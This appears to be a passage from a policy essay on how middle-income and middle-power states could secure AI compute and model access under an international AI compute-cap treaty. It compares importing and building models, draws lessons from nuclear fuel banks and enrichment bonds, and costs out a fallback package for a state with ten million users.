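In India's latest tender, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new chips in advance and hand it out as applicants come forward, Business Standard reports. This gives the data centres a secure income but shifts the cost of idle hours to taxpayers. If the purchase covers every hour, it would cost about 50 billion rupees at the average price of earlier rounds, or nearly half the mission's total budget.

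A state may be unable to use a model even when its weights are free. The UN University's rector writes in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an openly licensed model can stay out of reach for most people because the data, computers and expertise it needs are elsewhere.

At a UN internet forum, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI suggested using WhatsApp to reach people with poor connections until infrastructure improves, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). The suggestion is sensible for a country where a third of people are online, though her company sells access. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, replied in effect that developing countries do a lot with very little and would do more with better infrastructure. She also called the gaps "self-perpetuating", because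 investment goes where capacity already exists. If so, a treaty that gave chips only to states that already had the capacity to use them would keep other states from developing it.

### Whether machines teach skills

The first reply to the case for access is that people learn to run large machines by running them. This differs from the infant-industry argument that protected firms eventually become competitive. The reply is plausible for some skills. The Swiss engineers who traced a slowdown to a graphics driver could not have learned to do that through an API. But other useful skills, such as preparing data, testing answers and building retrieval systems, need only a licensed model and very few chips.

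The evidence for learning by doing is suggestive at best. Indian teams have launched several models with the mission's support, including Sarvam's two language models and a speech model from Gnani.AI. But the programme chose applicants partly for their experience, so their success shows that skilled teams can use compute but is little evidence that access to compute builds skill. The Swiss project improved its model on the second attempt, but its chips ran at 16% of nominal speed, compared with 21–32% on the first. The team may have learned a great deal about data and post-training, and the lower speed may reflect a busier machine.

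India has built supercomputers since the early 1990s and had 40 in its national research programme by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Decades of this work did not prevent the shortage of frontier researchers that Subbarao describes. Weather forecasting teaches people to operate large machines, but training a language model takes other skills too. The government evidently thinks chips alone won't build those skills, since the mission also aims to support 13,500 students and set up 570 AI laboratories.

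Trained engineers can also emigrate. Dennis and colleagues suggest local opportunities as a way to reduce this loss, and a national cluster would provide some. A treaty body could cheaply study whether the cluster keeps enough people in the country. If more teams apply for chips than can get them, the body could compare teams that narrowly succeeded with those that narrowly failed, and check three years later who was training models and in which country.

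Until such results exist, a small first delivery makes more sense than a large one. A team can learn to manage failures, save models and schedule jobs on 100 or 200 chips. The rest of the allotment could arrive as use grows, and would then be newer hardware.

### Running, lending or leasing idle chips

The second reply is that spare compute has other uses, whereas an unused subscription is worth nothing. In the example, the state has power for 1,050 chips and uses 420, which leaves 630 idle. By the earlier estimate, these could run an open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters for about four million people. But running a model domestically requires the same phones, digital records and trained clerks as an access guarantee does. If the chips are idle because those are scarce, switching from training to inference won't put them to use.

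Leasing avoids that difficulty because the customers can be abroad. Business Standard reports that India's government will probably encourage the mission's data centres to sell capacity to anyone in the world. The companies asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. Foreign customers would pay commercial rates, since the subsidised price is for Indian users.

For the state in the example, the 630 idle chips come to 5.5 million chip-hours a year. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used to value its own chips, they would be worth $11 million, but a site that loses power 30% of the time can't charge full price. If it sold half the hours at $1, it would earn about $2.8 million, enough to pay for the diesel and start attracting better customers. Lending the hours to a neighbour would earn nothing directly, but two small states with different busy seasons could use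 each other's idle chips.

The treaty would have to allow all this explicitly. A provider that donated chips for development may object when the recipient rents them to a foreign bank. Inspectors would need to know who the tenant is and add its jobs on the rented chips to any it runs elsewhere. Recipients would also need a guarantee that they won't lose their allotment for leasing part of it. Otherwise a government would have a reason to run pointless work on spare chips instead of leasing them out.

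An access guarantee could also offer some of this flexibility. If states could carry unused tokens over to the next year or transfer them to another member, they would lose less by starting slowly. Developers would resist unlimited carry-over, because a hundred states might claim several years of saved tokens in the same month and no one would have enough chips to serve them.

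## The strategic case for importing models and for building them

A government that could use all its chips would still have to decide whether training its own models was worth the money. Writers on "middle powers", roughly the states with sizeable economies but no frontier developer, have argued about this for some time, and more fiercely since June. They assume that American and Chinese developers will keep racing to build bigger models, so some of their advice may not hold if a treaty stops that.

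### Importing the best and keeping a spare

Leicht's *Import Imperatives* starts from the need for the best models. He argues that slightly better AI could decide which firms survive, much as microseconds already matter in high-frequency trading. AI-written filings and lawsuits could overwhelm an agency that has only a weak model to process them. Attackers will have near-frontier models whatever the defenders use.

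He thinks middle powers can't build such models because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and have no large market whose revenue would pay for the next model. He doesn't expect a cheaper kind of AI to change this, because searching for one also takes compute and the leading developers have repeatedly introduced new methods themselves.

He therefore advises governments to buy from several suppliers and run the most sensitive work on secure domestic machines. A weaker developer in a closely allied country, such as Mistral, could serve as a shared fallback. He is wary of doing much more, because a failing national champion can keep reporting progress and asking for another year while the government pushes its own offices to use the product. He gives the example of French civil servants who spend five minutes trying to log into a substitute for Zoom, then give up and phone each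 other.

### What building would take

In *The Moonshot*, written days after the US order that cut off Fable 5, Leicht (2026) sets out the case for building models instead of importing them. He reasons that if the best models decide economic and military strength, and the US can't be relied on to share them, a country needs its own frontier model at almost any price. No middle power could pay for one alone, so he proposes a coalition that would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join when they were ready to risk their ties with the US. The coalition would fund a body run like a private AI company, and a member that left would lose its stake.

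| Item, over four years | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political backlash, such as electricity subsidies and grants to host regions | $80 billion |
| About 3,150 staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
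| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new clusters are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies in the coalition | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, which he rounds to $500 billion. He claims only that the total is the right order of magnitude, and some entries are rough. For instance, 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year would cost $3–5 billion over four years, but he enters $10 billion. If all went well, the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said that every six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost.

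Leicht says this could be read either as a plan for serious governments or as proof that the whole idea is hopeless. He leans towards the second reading, and told Reed that probably no treasury would happily buy its share.

Leicht rejects the compromise of a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if the United States withholds its best models, the follower can't study the models it is supposed to copy, and if it doesn't, importing is cheaper. This is too simple, because a supplier can restrict access for only some customers, some uses or a few weeks, and a decent domestic model would be useful in all of those cases. Leicht grants that followers suit work on private data and slightly reduce American companies' leverage.

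### The infant-industry argument

In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel. The country had no iron ore reserves and little domestic demand, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, was in neighboring Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then declined to lend to the planned steelworks, POSCO. By 1985 POSCO had lower production costs than Nippon Steel. *Against Comparative Advantage* uses this history to argue against economists who tell middle powers not to build AI models. Comparative advantage can result from earlier investment, so a country that invests only in its present strengths may never develop new ones.

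The author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would waste public money. As an exercise, the author now makes the strongest case for such models. On this account, open models are an unreliable substitute, since Alibaba kept the two latest models in its Qwen series closed and Meta withheld one of its own partly because it had triggered internal safety thresholds.

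The proposal is less ambitious than the steel analogy implies. POSCO overtook its rivals, whereas the proposed national laboratories would only improve on the best open models and provide an "always-on fallback". Imports from the United States would remain the priority, which is close to Leicht's own position, and the main disagreement is over how much to put into the fallback. POSCO is also a single famous success, so it is little evidence of how often protected industries fail to become competitive.

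### Bargaining and pooling

Other writers look for something between a subscription and a $500 billion project. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies:

- Specialise in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does with ASML. This takes large investment and a good guess about what the leaders will need, and a foreign buyer may take the company away, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
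- Align with one superpower in return for guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates got good terms by offering capital and energy, but an aligned state may lose access to the other side's technology.
- Share costs and bargain as a bloc, as the EU tries to do.
- Hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with domestic systems in critical areas. Chatham House thinks this suits technically strong states such as Japan and Singapore.

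*The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, proposes that a coalition use its combined strengths in lithography, memory chips, energy and industrial data to demand access to frontier models before spending anything on building one. If that failed, the same coalition could start building. The essay acknowledges that ASML alone has given the Dutch almost no leverage over export controls and has attracted more American pressure. A workshop memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

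Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a strategy that avoids threats altogether. Middle powers would share large training runs and compute while each keeps control of its own applications. They would concentrate on robotics and critical infrastructure, where buyers care which country's law governs the operator. Governments would provide the demand through public procurement. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's planned AI gigafactories would receive up to €10 billion of public money. Even this more modest programme would need several hundred billion dollars.

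ORF Middle East (2026) is less concerned about frontier access. It considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work, and reports a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier. Relying on these models replaces one dependency with another, since nobody outside DeepSeek knows what went into the training, so ORF advises keeping the option to switch.

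### Sharing as dependence

Some critics think all of these bargains accept too much. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that "sharing" can keep poorer countries dependent and strengthen the United States and China. They point to earlier promises of sharing, noting that poorer countries supply genetic resources for medical research but usually don't get the resulting products, and that most have been left behind in space despite the UN's call to explore it for all humankind. They would rather see a state with market power, perhaps India, demand both frontier access and the means to develop AI at home.

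Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a later proposal by Leicht in which Europe combines its industrial data and expertise with American models. She expects the owners of the models and data centres to capture the value once factories depend on them, and argues that Europe should build its own stack, from compute to applications. Silicon Continent, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubts that the developers would gain so much where manufacturers keep full control of their data. The data clauses in contracts between manufacturers and developers are therefore at least as important as the price.

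### What a cap does to the cost of keeping up

About two-thirds of Leicht's $500 billion pays for chips, rented machines and power, in quantities meant to match developers who never stop expanding. Under a cap, a developer needs enough chips to train up to the ceiling and to run the experiments beforehand. The table estimates the number of chips needed to produce one model a year. It assumes 30% utilisation, H100s at 2025 prices and, as in the Swiss project, 22% of chip time for the final run. In *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, the caps on cluster speed limit the size of the final run, so for these two the estimate assumes that one cluster of the maximum size trains all year while others run experiments.

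| Proposal | Largest run in a year | H100s, including experiments | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Miotti's 2023 draft | 10^24 FLOP | about 490 | $15 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | about 4,900 | $150 million |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 9 × 10^25 FLOP | about 45,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Aguirre | about 9 × 10^26 FLOP | about 450,000 | $14 billion |

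Buildings, power and chips for serving users would cost extra. Even if buildings and power doubled the bill, the most expensive case would cost about a tenth of what Leicht budgets for chips and data centres. It would draw about 450 megawatts instead of 5 to 6 gigawatts, so fewer neighbours would object and need compensation. His 3 million chips are faster than H100s, but even at H100 speed they could reach 10^27 FLOP in ten days at 40% utilisation.

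Plans that look small today would be large under a cap. Brookings considers the roughly €30 billion planned for Europe's gigafactories small compared with the $700 billion that five American companies may invest in 2026. At the exchange rate Brookings uses, €30 billion is about $35 billion, more than twice the price of the chips in the last row. Noetra, a Japanese venture to develop models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips two generations newer than the H100. *A Narrow Path* would forbid this cluster because it is too big.

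Under a fixed compute ceiling, delay would also no longer raise the price of a frontier training run. If hardware keeps getting 1.3 times cheaper a year, a run at the ceiling would cost about 35% as much after four years, unless the treaty body limits chip production and prices rise. POSCO took some sixteen years to undercut Nippon Steel. A model developer that slow would have no hope of catching up in an open race, but under a fixed ceiling the compute needed for a frontier run would at least stay the same.

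All this depends on the cap lasting. The leading companies could keep adding chips for inference and, if the treaty collapsed, switch them to training within days. A coalition that had bought only the chips it needed under the cap would be back in the situation Leicht originally described, but with less time. A state that doubts the treaty will last therefore has a reason to buy more chips than it needs, and so does everyone else.

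### What the leaders would keep

With compute equal, skill and methods would decide which model is better. Leicht wants mostly former employees of American companies because they bring unpublished techniques with them, which he calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects such hires to bring less as the companies limit which secrets each employee knows. A treaty that also banned research into more efficient training might end this transfer of techniques, since a newcomer could hardly hire someone to teach a forbidden one. That would protect whatever lead the established companies had when the treaty took effect.

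Licensed developers would also still have an advantage in data. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that leading companies learn from how customers use their models and can pay for exclusive training tasks. A licensed developer serving a hundred governments would collect far more of this data than a new national laboratory. It could also run more copies of its model, so if inference stays unrestricted, a laboratory that matched the model still couldn't do as much work with it.

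A newcomer would also still want the leaders' coding agents, because even well-paid researchers work slowly without good ones. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing competing ones. A cap on training would not remove this dependence, so a state that chose to build its own models would still need to import others.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States would have less scope to refuse chip sales, but it could still apply pressure through its inspector, who could decline to approve the training run. Supply-chain leverage would probably weaken, because AI leaders barred from training larger models would need fewer new lithography machines. Memory chips and cheap electricity would hold their value better, because inference uses both.

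### How much the best model would matter

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, 2026) argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Leicht's arguments are strongest when progress is fast and the gap is large. A cap is meant to slow progress, and an eight-month lag matters less to a user if models improve less in that time.

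The gap should be small at 10^25 FLOP, where many countries could afford to train at the limit, and might last for years near 10^27. But a ceiling as strict as 10^24 FLOP could preserve the largest gap, because the best older models that Scher and colleagues would leave in use almost certainly took far more compute to train. Their owners would keep them, while nobody else could lawfully train an equal. If one of them took 10^26 FLOP, the earlier catch-up formula gives 4.2 years before a permitted run could match it, assuming training efficiency triples each year. A research ban would make the wait much longer. A state could match the largest new run with $15 million of chips, but it would still depend on whoever owned the old models. Miotti's ban on old models would avoid this, but it would also switch off services that people already use.

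### Which states each argument fits

Leicht's coalition makes the most sense under a ceiling near 10^27 FLOP. The EU, with Canada, Japan or South Korea, could pay for the chips in the last row of the table without much strain, but few of its members could do so alone. It is still just as doubtful that the coalition would stay together, though less money would be at stake.

A country with a good research team doesn't need a coalition to train a model using less than about 10^25 FLOP. Switzerland trained Apertus without one, and Brookings reports that Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. The infant-industry argument fits these countries best, because they have the engineers and the cap gives them time to catch up.

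A state with few engineers and unreliable power is still better off importing models, since compute was never its main shortage. But a cap with two or three licensed developers would also legally protect those companies from competition, so Caffarra's question about who captures the value would matter more. Stanford FSI finds it unclear what states without data, energy or a large market could offer in return for assured access. Under a treaty, they could offer their signature, and they would have the most bargaining power before signing.

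## Making the promise dependable and combining the two guarantees

A state that bargains before signing should ask for terms that will hold even if the other side later regrets them. Nuclear diplomats have worked on a similar problem for half a century. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, in which the isotope that splits easily makes up to 5% of the total, compared with 0.7% in nature. A country can buy this fuel abroad or enrich its own, but an enrichment plant can also produce uranium for bombs with fairly small changes. Suppliers have therefore tried to make imports so dependable that other states don't want their own plants.

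### Guaranteed fuel and national enrichment

Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) shows that this obliges parties to deliver very little. The article doesn't mention enrichment, and the negotiators rejected amendments that would have created a duty to supply fuel. The United States also made clear that its export controls would still apply. A similar article in an AI treaty would not have prevented the American order of June 2026. The vague promise still had some effect, since the IAEA's yearly technical assistance grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50% more than growth in prices, population and membership explains.

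The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is more specific. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for one full load of a typical large reactor, and donors pledged $150 million to cover its costs until 2036, according to the IAEA. A state can draw on it only under these IAEA conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state can't get the fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
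- The IAEA's latest report found that the state had not diverted nuclear material.
- The IAEA's board isn't examining any problem with inspections there.
- The state has an agreement that opens all its declared nuclear material to inspection.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a state's request qualifies, and the state pays the full cost of restocking the bank. An undated Astana Times article, *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, reports that no state had made a request since the bank opened in December 2019.

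This may simply mean that the market works, since most countries with reactors import fuel without trouble. But in 2011, Harvey's *From Theory to Reality* predicted that fuel banks would not restrain a state that wanted enrichment for prestige or as a step towards a bomb. Several states have kept or sought enrichment since then, for different reasons.

Iran now cites a failed supply deal as proof that it must enrich uranium at home. In 1974 the Shah lent $1 billion for Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, in return for the right to buy a tenth of its output. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the revolutionary government cancelled the purchases in 1979. When it asked for the fuel years later, France refused because the contract had expired. Iran recovered $1.6 billion in a settlement at the end of 1991 but never received any fuel. The Stimson Center,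 an American think tank, blames the Europeans, although Iran had cancelled first. The fuel bank could hardly have reassured Iran, because a state in dispute with the IAEA's board doesn't qualify.

South Korea had no such quarrel with its suppliers. It imports all the fuel for its 26 reactors, and more than 30% of it comes from Russia, a professor told Nuclear Engineering International. In late 2025 it won American support for enrichment in a package that also covered submarines and tariffs and committed South Korea to investing $350 billion. Any enrichment plant must be a joint venture with the United States, South Korea's main ally, which also keeps a veto over enrichment itself. The United States can therefore still block the second source of fuel that South Korea paid for.

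A nuclear agreement with the United States may soon give Saudi Arabia a path to enrichment too. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect this month. The Saudi government says it wants only reactor fuel, but its officials have also threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon (Arms Control Association, *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, 2026).

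When President George W. Bush offered a dependable supply of nuclear fuel in 2004 to states that renounced enrichment, some suspected him of trying to take away a right. The IAEA's fuel bank doesn't require renunciation, and the IAEA stresses that states remain free to build their own enrichment plants. An access guarantee that required a state to give up training its own models would probably arouse the same suspicion. Combining access with an allotment of compute would avoid that.

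### Where the comparison fails

Reactors usually run for a year or more between refuellings, so a country that loses its supplier has months to find another. An AI service can stop within minutes, and a state can prepare only by storing both weights and chips. The fuel bank's uranium is also not enough on its own, because it is a chemical compound that a factory must convert and make into fuel before a reactor can use it.

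A bank of model weights would never run out, because one set of weights can serve every state that has chips, whereas ninety tonnes of uranium can fill one reactor. Unlike uranium, however, models become obsolete.

The nuclear comparison also makes guaranteed imports look safer, and national production more dangerous, than they would be under a compute cap. Low-enriched uranium can't make a bomb without further enrichment, but a capable model can help with a cyberattack as delivered. An enrichment plant is a short step from a weapon, whereas the treaty's drafters consider a training run below the ceiling acceptable.

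Switching suppliers would be harder in AI. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export control list, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Finally, the fuel bank helps one state at a time, but the June order hit every foreign customer at once.

### What would make an access guarantee credible

A second supplier helps if the first raises its prices, goes bankrupt or is ordered to stop. But the pensions ministry can't switch if its software works with only one model, so Leicht advises countries to build their own connecting software and avoid data centre deals that tie them to one developer. Sending a tenth of requests to the second supplier all year would show whether the switch works. In June, Anthropic's customers could move to OpenAI the same evening, but two weeks later OpenAI restricted its newest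 model as well. A supplier outside American jurisdiction would have protected them better, though under a cap that supplier might well be Chinese, and the United States and China could act together.

The second supplier also needs spare chips. If a hundred states like the one in the earlier example lost a supplier that handled half their use, they would need about 185,000 chips elsewhere during working hours. Harvey describes a 2006 Japanese proposal that suggests a solution. Suppliers of nuclear fuel would tell the IAEA how much spare production capacity they had and sign standby agreements to use it for a state in need. An order like June's stops a model but not the chips it runs on, so in an AI version, cloud companies could agree in advance to rent those chips to other developers.

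Inference capacity in the recipient's country protects against shortages, and also against cut cables if it can run without a link abroad. Whether it protects against a government order depends on who controls the software. In June, a provider-run data centre or a server that needs a regular signal from its developer would have lost the models too. A disconnected installation would have kept working, but with an older model, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days.

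Keeping model weights in custody could protect states against a long cut-off. The developer would deposit an encrypted copy of each guaranteed model, with the software to run it, with a custodian in a third country. It would split the key among five holders in different countries so that any three could unlock the copy and no single government could force or block a release. Every few months, the custodian would load the model on test machines and check that it performs as well as the one on sale. If the trigger were met, the weights would go to attested servers in the affected states. Sending a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second line.

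The trigger is the hardest part to draft. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted its controls without having explained them, so a custodian asked to judge the reason for the suspension would have had little basis for a decision. A measurable trigger would work better, such as delivery of less than half the promised tokens for fourteen days. The June suspension lasted eighteen days, so a thirty-day trigger would never have been met. A seven-day trigger would have sent out a new model while its home government thought it dangerous, which no American administration is likely to accept.

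A possible compromise is to release only models that have been on general sale for at least six months, because the public would already know most of their dangers. This would have made no difference in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available, but it would matter in a broader or longer cut-off. Custody could still fail if the home government refused a licence for the deposit, if someone stole the copy, or if the chip makers obeyed an order to stop approving the servers. The last risk is smaller if the custodian can approve the servers itself.

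Minimum notice protects against commercial decisions, such as raising prices or retiring a model, but it did not protect against June's order. Recipient states could reasonably ask for the 180 days that the US Department of War gave itself to remove Claude. A home government would insist on an exception for emergencies, so the treaty should at least limit how long an emergency suspension can last without outside review.

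Penalties work only if they are large enough and the right party pays. On the earlier figures, a state with ten million dependent users would lose about $100 million over the twelve working days of a suspension like June's, while a refund of its fees would be about $3 million. Full compensation for a hundred such states would be $10 billion. A developer can't bear that cost for an order it didn't give, so the home state should be liable, with money deposited abroad in advance. Even then, a government that believes it faces a serious danger may pay and keep the model switched off. The Eurodif settlement also showed that a state can wait years for its money and never receive the fuel.

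An exemption from export controls would address the June order most directly. The nuclear equivalent is the enrichment bond, which Britain proposed in 2007 and the IAEA's board approved in March 2011. Under the bond, a supplier state commits to grant export licences if the IAEA's director general certifies that the recipient has met four conditions, which are similar to those for the fuel bank. For AI, Congress would have to pass a law barring the Commerce Department from requiring a licence to serve a state that the treaty body has certified. The bond would add little unless the certifier were independent of the United States and China.

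With such a law, Anthropic or a foreign ministry could have asked a court to lift the June order for certified states. The protection would still be incomplete, because Congress can repeal a law, a president may claim emergency powers, and courts are slow. Harvey concedes that no court could punish a state for breaking an enrichment bond, but thinks others could then accuse the state of acting for purely political reasons.

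The developer must also know which users come from exempt states, and in June Anthropic couldn't tell. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. The exemption needs such controls, but they also make it easier to cut off a single country.

### Making a compute guarantee last

Chips delivered in advance are safe from a refused export licence and from an order like June's, but buying them all early gets less computing for the money. If computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, a state that spent the budget for 1,500 H100s in three yearly instalments would get the equivalent of about 2,000. However, instalments would leave two-thirds of the budget exposed to a change in export rules like those of 2025. One answer is to phase in the recipient's obligations along with the deliveries, so that it doesn't open all its facilities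 to inspection before most of the chips have arrived.

Spare parts cover the gradual loss of capacity afterwards. At a failure rate of 10% a year, a state needs about 170 extra chips, costing $5.2 million, to keep 1,500 working through one year without deliveries. Four years would take almost 800 extra chips, costing $25 million. The state also needs spare switches, pumps and power supplies, plus copies of all the drivers. Inspectors would want the spare chips under seal, since 170 working chips are a cluster far above Scher and colleagues' threshold.

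A replacement schedule would oblige the supplier to replace each failed chip within, say, ninety days of inspectors certifying its destruction. The schedule could fail if the inspectors were slow or the exporting government refused a licence. The treaty body could reduce the risk from a refused licence by keeping its own stock. A reserve of 15,000 H100s would cover a year's losses for a hundred states with 1,500 chips each. It would cost about $470 million, three times the fuel bank's budget. The reserve would lose nearly a quarter of its value every year as hardware improves, so the body would have to keep selling old chips and buying new ones.

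### A package for a middle-income state

Suppose a middle-income state has ten million users, as in the earlier example, and 500,000 of them are officials in essential services such as hospitals, tax offices and emergency dispatch. It buys general access from two licensed developers in different jurisdictions. It also keeps a small number of chips at home to run an open-weight fallback model for the officials, and a few more to adapt models to its own languages and rules.

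The fallback in this example is the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters. If each official uses 40,000 tokens a day, twice the usual allowance, the model has to process 2 × 10^10 tokens, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, that takes 139 H100s over a ten-hour day. The published test of a DeepSeek model on 96 chips gives nearly the same figure, 142, for an even mix of reading and writing. Two sites with 96 chips each would leave some spare capacity, and if one burned down, the other could still handle about two-thirds of the load.

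| Part | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| General access from two suppliers | about 3,700 of the suppliers' chips at busy hours | $65 million |
| Fallback for 500,000 officials | 192 H100s at two sites | $3 million |
| Training allotment for adaptation | 200 H100s | $3.1 million |
| Spares for one year without deliveries | 44 H100s | $0.3 million |

The total is about $71 million a year, or $7 per user, with the suppliers' chips valued at $2 an hour. The cost of the state's own chips is spread over four years, and doubled for those in use to cover buildings and power. The total excludes salaries and the developers' research costs. The state's own chips account for only about 9% of it.

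In a year, 200 chips supply about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. If 22% of that went to final training runs, as in the Swiss project, the state could do about four runs a year at Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP for adapting older models. If power cuts and low use reduced the chips' output to 28% of its potential, as in the earlier example, the state could do about one.

If access were cut off completely, the state could switch the training chips to inference. All 392 chips could then serve the officials in full and give everyone else about 3,800 tokens a day, roughly a fifth of the normal allowance. If 10% of chips failed each year and none were replaced, the two fallback sites alone could meet the officials' demand for about three years.

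It is unclear whether the fallback is worth its $3 million a year. If the officials' service saves each person ten minutes a day, keeping it running is worth about $2.1 million a week. The fallback then pays for itself if the state loses access for about seven working days a year, or has a suspension as long as June's every twenty months. The ten-minute average understates the loss when a hospital can't admit patients, but the estimate also assumes that the fallback is as useful as the model it replaces. In June, the officials would have moved to an older licensed model and left the fallback off.

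Several weaknesses would remain even if everyone kept to the terms. Private companies that built their products on a licensed model would have to share the small remaining allowance with everyone else. Officials who had never used the fallback would struggle with it in an emergency, so the state should run its offices on it for a day every few months and accept the lost time. If the national language needs twice as many tokens as English, the fallback needs twice as many chips, which would add an affordable $3 million a year.

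Keeping the fallback up to date may be harder. If developers stopped publishing weights, the state would depend on the models it had already downloaded, which would fall well behind under a loose ceiling. Having custody of licensed weights would help only if the models were small enough to run on the state's own chips.

The package would also disappoint a government that wants equal standing as well as a reliable service. Two hundred training chips can adapt a model, but if experiments take most of their time, they can't train one that reaches even the strictest ceiling within a year. South Korea had 26 working reactors and still wanted enrichment, so some states would probably accept these terms at first and ask for a larger allotment later. The treaty could let a state's allotment grow as it showed that it was using its chips, and could bar the United States and China from changing the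 conditions for growth without the recipients' consent.
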